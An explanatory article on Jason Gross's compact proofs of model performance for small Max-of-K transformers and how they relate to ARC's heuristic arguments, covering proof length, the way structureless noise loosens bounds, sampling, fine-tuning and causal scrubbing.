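# Jason Gross on formal proofs and ARC's heuristic arguments

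## What are compact proofs and heuristic arguments?

Compact proofs and heuristic arguments are two ways of drawing conclusions about a neural network from its weights, the numbers set by training, rather than only from a sample of its outputs. A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of performance, while a heuristic argument gives a best estimate of performance without a guarantee. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, told Daniel Filan in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a heuristic argument can be read as a proof about the structured parts of a network, combined with a probabilistic estimate for the parts that look random. He called this a personal take, and "not at all" that of the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that developed heuristic arguments. Noise inside networks makes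 short proofs weak, and Gross lists heuristic arguments among the possible remedies.

Gross came to neural networks from software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. During his doctorate he was on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol used for secure web pages. He also helps develop Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs step by step). ARC's theory group funded the compact-proofs project, and Paul Christiano, then at ARC, "loosely advised" it, according to the slides for Gross's seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*.

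Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and turned into a way of grading mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes) to find out what algorithm it runs. The idea is that real understanding of a network should make a proof about it shorter.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on Max-of-K, a toy task in which a network must output the largest of K numbers. Their main models take four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model is a very small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with one layer and one attention head. The attention head sets how much each input number counts towards the output. The researchers trained 151 models from different random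 starting points. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

The theorem to prove about such a model has the form "the average score is at least b". In this paper the score is plain accuracy and every input sequence is equally likely, though the template accepts any score that someone can define formally. A proof has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument, Q, that C never returns too high a number, whatever weights go into it:

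C(M′) ≤ the true expected score of M′, for every model M′ of that architecture.

Running C on the model M gives b = C(M), and Q guarantees that b is a lower bound. Gross and his colleagues wrote Q on paper and C as an ordinary program. The complete proof is Q together with a record of C's run on M. Since Q holds for all weights, a C based on a mistaken interpretation of the model returns a weak bound, but the theorem is still true.

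Even the list of weights is much longer than any reasonable Q, so Gross and colleagues take the amount of computation needed to run C as the proof length. They count arithmetic operations, and also measure how fast the computation grows with the size of the model and its input. The length includes only the work of checking the proof, not months spent studying the network or computer time spent searching for a useful object to put into the proof. The other measure of quality is tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy, so a proved bound of 45% for a model that scores 90% has a tightness of one half.

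Two proofs require no understanding of the model. The trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true by definition and takes no computation. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) input sequences, and its bound equals the true accuracy. This takes about a minute for sequences of four numbers, but Gross told Filan that twenty numbers would take something like the training time of GPT-4, because each additional number multiplies the count of sequences by the size of the vocabulary. One can also run the model on only half of the inputs, choosing ones it gets right, and prove a bound of 50%. Varying that fraction gives a straight line of bound against computation, from the trivial proof up to the true accuracy. To show that it contributes anything, an interpretation has to yield a better bound for the same computation.

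The number of operations in one of the paper's proofs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ that brute force needs, and the accuracy it guarantees still averages 95.3% across the models. According to Gross, the only insight behind this first reduction is that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

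The missing 4.6 percentage points come from how a proof handles that error. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation: they overwrite the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, for instance with zeros, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues did this to the part of the attention computation that depends on a number's position in the sequence. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by the usual standard that part does nothing. But a theorem about the real network still has to account for it. A proof therefore amounts to what the paper calls a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever of their possible values hurt performance most and counts only the performance that remains.

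Doing this for each input separately would save nothing, so a compact proof also sorts inputs into groups and takes the worst case within each group. The cubic proof examines only sequences with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the least favourable order. Each shortcut shortens the proof but can loosen the bound.

### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often have a good idea of an answer long before anyone can prove it. For example, someone who hasn't computed any of the first 100 decimals of pi has no reason to favour one digit over another, so they would guess that 1/10 of them, or ten, are zeros. If they also know of no relation between neighbouring digits, they would guess that two zeros appear side by side with probability 1/10 × 1/10, or about once every hundred positions.

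That multiplication is the subject of Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Written with E for the expected value, or average, of a quantity, their default is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

It applies until somebody gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

The estimate for pi changes in a similar way. Computing the first 20 decimals reveals no zeros, so the estimate drops from ten to eight, because a tenth of the remaining eighty digits are still expected to be zeros. One could also infer from this sample that zeros are rare in pi generally, but ARC deliberately keeps that kind of reasoning separate from heuristic arguments. Eight is the correct answer. The next ten decimals also contain no zeros, which lowers the estimate to seven and makes it less accurate. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will happen to any estimator, however good,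 and that someone who chooses arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

Proving that pi's binary digits are random in the long run is far harder. *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (Bailey and Crandall, 2001) derives this result only by assuming, without proof, a general hypothesis about dynamical maps.

The 2022 paper's leading example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate for x and x + 2 both being prime is 1/(ln N)². Known corrections raise this by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is always odd when x is an odd prime. Applied to x and x + 1, the same default predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability in such an estimate accounts for chance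 but not for the possibility that everyone has missed something.

To turn this into a method, the paper separates the argument from the program that uses it. A heuristic argument is a formal object that describes some structure, such as a correlation. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of these arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, explained how the two work together in an earlier interview with Filan. To estimate the average of A times B, the estimator multiplies their averages by default. Given an argument that A and B vary together, it adds their covariance, which makes the answer exact. A proof checker, by contrast, establishes nothing about a quantity until someone supplies a complete proof.

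For a neural network, Xu would start by carrying averages forward through the whole computation as if everything in it were independent. This can give the wrong answer, as it does for a small logic circuit in the 2022 paper where two gates share an input. Treating the gates as independent gives the circuit an estimated 30/64 chance of outputting 1, but the true chance is 2/8. An argument that accounted for the shared input would correct the estimate.

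Running the circuit on random inputs would also have exposed the error, and ARC concedes that sampling is often the more convincing evidence. ARC wants an alternative because sampling is infeasible for very rare events (distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples) and doesn't explain why the output is what it is. A short proof does explain this, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that its explanatory value doesn't come from its certainty. If they are right, an argument without that certainty could explain the output just as well.

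All this remained informal in 2022, and the paper's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the intuitively good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. It lists six properties that such an estimator should have:

- it returns a constant when asked for a constant;
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates;
- it respects proofs;
- it ignores irrelevant arguments;
- it ignores the order and repetition of arguments;
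- it presumes independence.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and they could state two of them only informally. ARC's follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but found difficulties with each way of making that precise.

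### What an estimator must do with a proof

The requirement that connects the two methods is called "respect for proofs". In the 2022 paper, it means that if π is a proof that X ≥ 0, there should be a corresponding heuristic argument π* such that the estimator, given π* and any other arguments, returns an estimate of X that is at least 0. The requirement is relative to a proof system, and the paper's aim is an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible.

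Suppose a compact proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least 0.95, and let X be the accuracy minus 0.95. Then X ≥ 0, so the estimate of X cannot be negative. Because estimates add up, the estimate of the accuracy cannot fall below 0.95, whatever arguments come later. In the 2024 paper's two-sided version, a proof that a quantity lies between two bounds keeps the estimate between them. A brute-force proof, where the bounds coincide, fixes the estimate completely. Xu told Filan that one available formalisation of heuristic arguments is "they're just proofs". He objected that this would make the arguments too hard to find, and said that being compact is part of what a heuristic argument is.

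Meeting the requirement is difficult. The best candidate in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, covariances and their higher-order analogues through a computation and sets whatever it does not track to zero. It has the other desired properties but not this one. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting that covariance to zero gives an expected value of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², even though a one-line proof shows that a square is never negative.

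Relying on proved bounds alone fails too. The paper considers an estimator that always returns the midpoint between the best proved bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives ½ for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. Estimating A and B at ½ each and presuming they are independent gives ¼ for each product, which adds up to the correct total.

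A heuristic estimate is based on the correlations that people have noticed so far. A proof has to rule out "any other correlations or coincidences", as Christiano and colleagues put it, which is much harder and usually calls for different techniques. Suppose a hundred leftover terms in a network can each move an output up or down by 0.01. With no further information about them, a proof must allow for all hundred pushing the same way, which would shift the output by 1. If an estimator treats the terms as independent and equally likely to push up or down, its estimate of the typical shift is about 0.1, because most of the terms would cancel. If the terms do in fact line up and nobody has noticed, the proved bound still holds, but the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

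## Why does noise make short proofs weak?

Structureless noise is a key obstacle to shortening the proofs about Max-of-K models. Gross and colleagues use the term for what remains of the weights after one subtracts the explanation, with no pattern that a proof can use. The models answer more than 99.9% of inputs correctly. A fairly short proof guarantees 95% accuracy on average, but the guarantee drops to 28% in the kind of proof that takes the least computation to check. About half of that drop comes from noise in a single part of the network.

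### What the models learned

Gross and colleagues trained each of the 151 models on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. They worked out the algorithm from the weights of one model, then confirmed with summary measurements that the others work the same way.

The model gives every number in the sequence a score, attends more to numbers with higher scores, and copies the number it attends to into the output. The score depends almost entirely on the number's size, and rises by 1.236 on average when the number rises by 1. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The last number in the sequence also affects the output directly, without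 going through the attention head, but this effect is very small.

### How the guarantee falls as proofs get shorter

The paper compares 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, whose cost grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. These are some of the averages across the 151 models, from the paper's December 2024 version:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
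|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, quadratic attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof can check each of the 64³ (262,144) combinations of three numbers separately. A sub-cubic proof can only check each of the 4,096 pairs, so it has to take separate worst cases for quantities that depend on each other. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the correct answer's lead and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two parts always cancel, but the first part's worst case is 0, at y = 0, and the second's is −10, at y = 10. Adding these worst cases gives −10, as if y could have both values at once.

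Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

The proofs in the last two rows of the table treat the direct path the same way but handle the noise in the attention scores differently. The 61.0% proof multiplies out some of the matrices that produce the scores, while the 28.3% proof multiplies out none. In a model this small, the weaker proof takes almost as much computation to check, because both proofs still multiply out the matrices for the copying step, which accounts for most of the computation. The weaker proof's advantage is that the computation needed to check the attention scores would grow more slowly in a larger model.

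Short proofs are much more useful when the input is longer. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. By the paper's estimate, that is about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, and it is far more than the GPT-4-sized computation Gross mentioned to Filan. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average, while the quadratic proof guarantees 32%. The models' true accuracy, which Gross and colleagues could only estimate by sampling, is about 99.5%.

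### Noise in a product of four matrices

One can write the attention scores as a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, where each row is a possible last number in the sequence and each column is a number that the model might attend to. The network doesn't store this table. It stores smaller matrices, and the table is a product of four of them:

scores = E_q · Q · Kᵀ · Ēᵀ

E_q and Ē turn numbers into lists of 32 values, and Q and K (the "query" and "key" matrices) determine how those lists combine into a score.

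The table is nearly "rank one", which means that every row is almost a multiple of the same row. Two lists of 64 numbers therefore describe nearly all of it. The list for the rows is roughly constant, and the list for the columns rises with the size of the number. The table's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns, show how close it is to rank one. The largest averages about 7,800 across the models, and the next largest about 13.

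To isolate the noise, Gross and colleagues removed the two strongest patterns from each of E_q and Ē, and the strongest one from each of Q and K. The remaining entries look much like random draws from a bell curve. Gross told Filan he thinks replacing the whole table with its rank-one part slightly improves the network's performance, which would mean that, by the usual standard of ablation, the rest of the table does nothing.

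A proof still has to limit how much the product of the four remainders could favour one number over another. The relevant quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For the model trained from random seed 123, the paper compares several ways of bounding it. In this table, v is the vocabulary size (64) and d is the width of the model (32):

| Method | Cost grows with | Largest difference within a row |
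|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 (exact) |
| Row-difference trick on a partly multiplied product | vd² | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | vd² | about 43 |
| Row-difference trick, applied recursively | vd | 97 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | vd | 2,732 |

The row-difference trick works on a product of two matrices, A and B. The difference between entries i and j in row r of the product is

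Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

The trick replaces this with a quantity that can only be larger:

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · max over i, j of (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

This takes little compute because one can find the maximum once for each row of B and reuse it for every row of A. But the trick makes every term positive and uses the worst pair of columns for each term separately, so terms that cancel in the network add up in the bound. Multiplying some of the matrices first and using the trick once gives 5.67, while using it at every stage, with no matrix multiplication, gives 97.

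The other two methods measure each matrix separately and multiply the results. One uses the largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any list of numbers. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product is about 30. Multiplying by √2, because the bound compares two entries, gives about 43. The other method uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It gives the bound of 2,732, which Gross and colleagues call "unusably large".

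Both measures give tighter bounds when applied after multiplying the matrices. The product's largest singular value gives a bound of 10.7, and its Frobenius norm gives about 17. Most of the looseness comes from assuming the worst case for each of the four matrices separately and then multiplying those worst cases together.

From the paper's figures, we can calculate how large the noise is in steps between consecutive numbers. The average rise of 1.236 per step is measured after the network divides its scores by √32, so before the division one step is worth 1.236 × √32 ≈ 7. The actual noise, 1.85, is about a quarter of a step, so it can't make 40 outscore 41. A bound of 97 is about 14 steps, so the proof has to allow for 28 outscoring 41. The bound of 2,732 is about 390 steps, although the numbers only run from 0 to 63.

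Allowing for 14 steps of noise rules out most inputs, because by a direct count only about 40% of sequences have a largest number at least 14 above all the others (ignoring ties for the largest). Replacing the 5.67 with the 97 also lowers this model's proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

Comparing models also supports this explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the same type of proof tends to give tighter bounds for models whose attention scores are closer to rank one. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

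### Worst-case and typical error

The bounds grow so quickly because they don't account for cancellation. If the leftover terms have equal size and random signs, the ratio of the worst-case sum to the typical sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. For 1,024 terms of 0.01 or −0.01, the worst case is 10.24 and the typical size is about 0.32, a ratio of 32.

Longer products make this worse. Each entry in the product of four matrices is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. If those terms were all the same size and had random signs, the worst case would be about 181 times the typical one. Each additional matrix of the same width would multiply that ratio by √32, or about 5.7. The row-difference trick does better because it keeps some information about the matrices, but its bound of 97 is still 52 times the true value.

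Proving that the terms cancel requires knowing something about their signs. If the signs followed a pattern, one could prove cancellation by stating the pattern and checking it. When the signs look random, Gross and colleagues know of no way to get a good bound without multiplying the matrices out.

In a related example, Gross told Filan that random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But confirming this for a particular set of directions means comparing every pair. He said a faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chose the directions systematically.

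### Why not just multiply the matrices?

Filan objected to Gross that multiplying a few matrices takes little compute compared with running a network on every possible input. Gross agreed that it "isn't that bad", even for a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000. Multiplying the matrices is easy in the Max-of-K models, and Gross and colleagues got the exact figure of 1.85 that way. They also looked for bounds that avoid the multiplication, because a proof whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of weights could be the shortest one available.

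Gross's answer was that most networks have nonlinearities between their matrices. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without nonlinearities, one can multiply a series of matrices into a single matrix that works for every input. With ReLUs, this fails because the input determines which values become zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, compare the two cases by counting parameters. A series of k matrices, each m × m, reduces to m² numbers if nothing comes between them, but with ReLUs one needs all km².

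A proof then has to cover the different ways the nonlinearities might interact. Ten ReLUs already allow up to 1,024 combinations of zeroed and unchanged values. Filan suggested that this basically amounts to running the network on every input again, and Gross agreed.

This part of the argument goes beyond the Max-of-K experiment, because those models have one layer and no ReLUs. The four-matrix example shows how worst cases compound, but in a setting where the problem is easy to avoid. For deeper networks, the paper offers only speculation that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. In slides for NeurIPS 2024, Gross and colleagues list suppressing an exponential in the number of layers as an open problem.

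### Proofs about networks with ReLUs

Gross co-wrote two later papers on small networks that do contain ReLUs. Both papers report trouble with loose bounds, but neither attributes it to structureless noise alone.

Yip and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Previous work had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. The neurons fall into a few groups, each with a curve of its own frequency.

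When they ran their main model on every input, the rectangles missed the integral by only 3% to 5% of its average size, depending on the frequency. The error bounds they could prove in time proportional to the size of the layer were 48% to 70%. Any bound under 100% counts as informative here, but these are at least ten times the actual error. They also limit only the error in the layer's output, whereas the Max-of-K bounds guarantee accuracy.

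The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the proof can limit how far the curve moves from the top of a rectangle within a short distance. It then adds up the largest possible errors as if they all had the same sign. In the network, places where the rectangles overlap too much can lie next to places where they are too sparse, and the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently. They attributed the loose bounds to their incomplete understanding of the integration, so a better explanation might tighten them.

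The result held in more than one model. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation predicts. They calculated errors separately for each frequency in those 100 models. In 82% of cases, the measured errors were all below 10%, and the median proved bound in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

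In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained strong accuracy guarantees for many of their models, but saved far less computation than the cubic proof does for Max-of-K. Their networks learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

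The proof uses the interpretation to build an idealised version of the network. It calculates how far the correct answer leads the alternatives in that version, then bounds how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct only if the lead is too large for that difference to eliminate.

For 45% of the trained networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than brute force. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from earlier explanations of the same type of network. The difference between the real and idealised networks includes both noise and any mistakes in the interpretation, so we can't tell from a weak guarantee which of them caused it.

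## What would Gross put in place of a full proof?

Gross would keep proofs for the parts of a network that people understand and accept estimates for the rest. He described heuristic arguments this way to Filan in March 2025, but this is his own reading, not ARC's. The estimates could come from default heuristic arguments or from some kind of sampling.

Gross didn't spell out what this would mean for a Max-of-K model, but one can sketch it. Let ε be the most that the noise in the attention scores can favour one number over another. Understanding the rest of the network then gives a theorem of the form

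accuracy ≥ b(ε),

where b falls as ε rises. A full proof also needs a proved value for ε, and the cheapest methods gave values far above the true one. On Gross's reading, one would estimate ε instead. The theorem about b would still be true, but the final accuracy figure would be only as reliable as the estimate.

### Why he started with proofs

Filan asked Gross why he hadn't used a probabilistic method from the beginning. Gross thought it was "a great approach" and had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He started with proofs because he understood them better and their foundations are more solid. Mathematicians have long-established rules for what counts as a proof and for how to combine proofs. With proofs, he also had little need to deal with randomness or to assume that separate procedures are independent.

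How guarantees combine matters because an argument about a network has many steps. Combining two proved bounds loses no certainty, but if two estimates each hold with 95% probability, the chance that both hold could be anywhere from 90% to 95%, depending on how often they fail together. With a hundred such steps and no information about how the failures are related, there might be no guarantee left that all the estimates hold.

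To find out what the weaker method would gain, Gross wanted to measure how the tightness of the bounds depends on the number of sampled points and the length of the remaining proof. He had no results on this at the time of the interview.

### Heuristic arguments and sampling

Gross's list of remedies for noise changed during 2024. In February, he named heuristic arguments and a Lagrange multiplier (a tool for optimising one quantity while constraining another) "on various parts of the proof". The slides for his October talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), omit the Lagrange multiplier and list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as options. The slides he and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS that December list the same three.

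Heuristic arguments are the only remedy on all three lists. Gross and colleagues also end the Max-of-K paper by hoping that future work could relax worst-case ablations to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", citing Christiano, Neyman and Xu. In this approach, an estimator would treat the leftover weights as independent until someone pointed out a relation between them. ARC has tried this on the same model. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* comes with a draft heuristic estimator by Gabriel Wu, who was then visiting ARC. More recently, ARC has reported estimation methods "competitive with sampling" for expectations of random products.

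In the interview, Filan proposed computing a random sample of the entries in the product of the leftover matrices, perhaps √N of the N entries, instead of all of them. If the sampled entries all turned out small, one could infer that most of the others are small too. The randomness would come from the choice of entries, so the method would require no assumptions about the weights. Filan thought that treating the weights as random would probably be a mistake if someone might have chosen them adversarially.

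Filan wondered whether computing even one entry would require multiplying out the two middle matrices. It doesn't, because one can start with a single row of the first matrix and work from left to right. In the Max-of-K models, one entry takes 2,080 multiplications this way, against about 262,000 for the whole table. Computing 64 sampled entries separately would therefore take about half as many multiplications as computing all 4,096, so sampling is hardly worthwhile there. The saving is much greater in a large network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, computing a thousand entries would take about 1,300 times fewer multiplications than computing the full table.

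Such a sample supports a limit on how many entries are large. If 1,000 randomly chosen entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the table's entries are large. In a table of 2.5 billion entries, that could still be 7.5 million, and the sample gives no limit on their size. A small share of large entries can affect only some of the inputs, so this may be good enough for a claim about average accuracy, but it isn't good enough for a claim about every input.

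Gross raised a different difficulty, which is that paths through a network share matrices. In a Max-of-K model, the matrix that turns numbers into lists of values feeds the attention scores, the copying step and the direct path to the output. One therefore has to decide whether to draw separate samples for each path or reuse them, and how to combine the results into an estimate of the output. Suppose the noise from each of three paths typically shifts an output by 1. Their sum is typically about 1.7 if the shifts are independent, but 3 if they always point the same way. Sampling each path separately doesn't show which case holds. Gross said that "the most naive thing" might work, but that he hadn't gone through the details.

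### Changing the network

Another approach is to fine-tune the finished network, which means training it further, until a proof becomes possible. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that tried this, and he distinguished two kinds of noise. Some of it does nothing anywhere in the network, so further training may be able to push it towards zero. The rest is a side effect of parts that do something important elsewhere, so removing it would damage the network.

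For the second kind, Gross suggested derandomisation, which replaces something that works on average with something that works by design. In his example of nearly perpendicular random directions, someone would instead choose the directions systematically, so that a general argument could bound how much any two overlap.

A construction that Gross did not give shows how this could work for 64 directions in 32 dimensions, the sizes in the Max-of-K models. The first 32 directions are the coordinate axes. The other 32 have coordinates that are all either 1/√32 or −1/√32, with the signs arranged to make these directions perpendicular to one another, which is always possible when the dimension is a power of two. Two directions from the same set don't overlap, and two from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√32, or about 0.18. That short argument covers all 2,016 pairs. For random directions, the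 typical overlap is about the same, but finding the largest overlap requires checking the pairs.

Gross expected to need similar changes in other parts of a network, and said he hadn't yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up this way. Unlike the other two remedies, this one could end in a full proof. But the proof would be about the altered network. That network would have to perform as well as the original to be worth using.

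### Causal scrubbing

Gross says a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, a method for testing interpretations of neural networks. Lawrence Chan, who later co-authored the Max-of-K paper, published the method with colleagues in 2022. The researcher first states which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what information each part carries. They then run the network, replacing internal values with those from other, randomly chosen inputs wherever the interpretation implies that the swap should make no difference. The interpretation passes if the network still performs about as well as it did before the swaps.

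One could test the claim that a Max-of-K model ignores the order of the numbers by running the model on one sequence while taking everything that depends on position from another sequence. A proof would have to use the least favourable positions instead of random ones.

Both methods therefore describe a simplified computation, then check how far the real network departs from it. Gross would also count the compute used in both steps, because causal scrubbing measures only whether an explanation is faithful, and by that measure the best explanation of a network is the whole network. Counting the parts in the explanation doesn't fix this, since one could define a single part that runs the entire network. Filan suggested measuring how far the description can be compressed, as with a zip file. Gross replied that if a network computed the maximum perfectly, "it computes max" would be a very short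 description that left out how the network does it.

Random replacement can also pass a mistaken interpretation, which in a compact proof could only weaken the bound. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that, on artificial examples where the right answer was known, the method recognised correct interpretations but also passed some incorrect ones, mainly because opposite effects cancelled out. For instance, if the replacements raise accuracy from 80% to 90% on half of the inputs and lower it to 70% on the other half, the average doesn't change and the mistake goes unnoticed.

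### How random is the noise?

Estimating the noise as if it were random works well only if the noise is close to random. After the Max-of-K paper came out, a reader asked whether anyone had tried replacing the supposed noise with random numbers. Gross answered in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies* that the real noise in their model was about four standard deviations worse than random.

In a test described in the paper's appendix, Gross and colleagues took the four leftover matrices from the model with random seed 123 and randomized their entries, 100 times by reshuffling the actual entries and 100 times by drawing new ones from a bell curve. With both methods, the largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 1.85 for the real matrices.

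The leftover weights have some structure, since the errors are larger where the numbers are larger. Gross and colleagues suspect the training data caused this. When the largest of four random numbers is 60, the next largest is about 15 below it on average, but when the largest is 20, the gap is only about 5. A little noise among the large numbers therefore does less harm, which would weaken the pressure in training to remove it.

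For this model the deviation hardly matters. An estimate of 1.31 is about 30% too low, but both 1.31 and 1.85 are too small to change which number gets the most attention. Giving an estimator the pattern in the errors as a further argument could also correct the estimate.

Across the paper's 151 models, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 31.6% when it uses the bounds on the noise in the attention scores that take the least compute, and 70.2% when it multiplies the matrices out. Even a perfect estimate of this noise would therefore add only about 39 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap to 99.92% comes from other shortcuts, such as taking separate worst cases for quantities that depend on each other, so closing it would mean relaxing those steps too.

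In the same comment, Gross described less encouraging, "(very) preliminary" results from networks trained on modular addition. As the proofs got shorter and left more of the network unexplained, replacing the unexplained part with random numbers made the bounds much looser, in much the same way as assuming the worst case did. He concluded that there was only a narrow band of interpretations for which the unexplained part is structureless but can't be proved harmless.

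If that is right, relaxing the standard of proof helps less than one might hope. Outside the band, either the leftover part is small enough for a proof to handle, or it contains structure that the network depends on. In the second case, an estimate that treats the leftover part as random will also be poor, and the remedy is to understand the network better. Similarly, Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof in his own work on modular addition, he found something he hadn't understood.

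The results that Yip and colleagues later published on modular addition are harder to classify, because it isn't clear whether the errors cancel through a pattern that someone could find and prove, or through a coincidence that one could only estimate. A good estimate of the cancellation would come much closer to the measured errors than the proved bounds did.

Gross's comment gives no figures for the modular-addition experiment, and the Max-of-K test covers a single model. After both results, he still called the probabilistic approach promising in 2025.

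### What a weaker guarantee loses

Gross illustrated the value of a full proof with a web browser. Suppose someone proves that the browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Without mentioning attacks, this seemingly trivial property also rules out remote code execution, a serious class of attacks in which an attacker uses a web page to run any program they like on the user's computer. An attacker who could do that could also make the browser print.

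Weakening "never" to "very rarely" loses this. If only one web page in a billion can make the browser print unasked, an attacker may still write that page, because attackers don't choose pages at random from the distribution used to measure rarity.

The theorems about Max-of-K don't have this strength either, because they are about average accuracy. A guarantee of 95% allows the model to fail on one sequence in twenty. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategy can also target statements such as "there is no input that does this" or "at most n inputs do", but that the bounds might be much worse. Even the average-case proofs provide certainty about particular inputs, because they count sequences that the model must get right, whereas an estimate of 95% wouldn't establish that the model gets any particular sequence right.

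Ruling things out also makes proofs demanding. Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows, which would require describing the processes of growth and also showing that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person, including those that are lethal in tiny doses. He said interpretability researchers spend little time on such questions.

### Large models

Asked how far compact proofs could go with models like GPT-4, Gross said he didn't expect useful proofs for models deployed as they are. The exception would be a proof that amounts to running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few near-duplicates, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalisation of a word. He thought most interpretations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would destroy the bound.

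Some model designs would shorten a brute-force proof. DeepSeek-V3 has over 600 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each piece of text, and Gross estimated that a proof about it should be roughly as long as one for a model with 40 billion weights. That reduces the length by a factor of about fifteen, which is small compared with the number of texts such a model could receive.

He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where people would be willing to change the model to fit whatever partial interpretation they had. He saw no fundamental obstacle there, though it would take a lot of difficult work. For a critical system, he would avoid deploying the original network at all. He would simplify it, work out the principles it uses, and have an AI write a new program that uses the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

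Gross would often have a general model write a small program for the critical task, then prove things about that program instead of the network. Filan objected that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has managed to write programs that do these jobs as well. Some high-stakes tasks might therefore need a system too messy to prove things about. Gross accepted that this was possible, but thought future AI systems might be able to explain such a system well enough for a proof.

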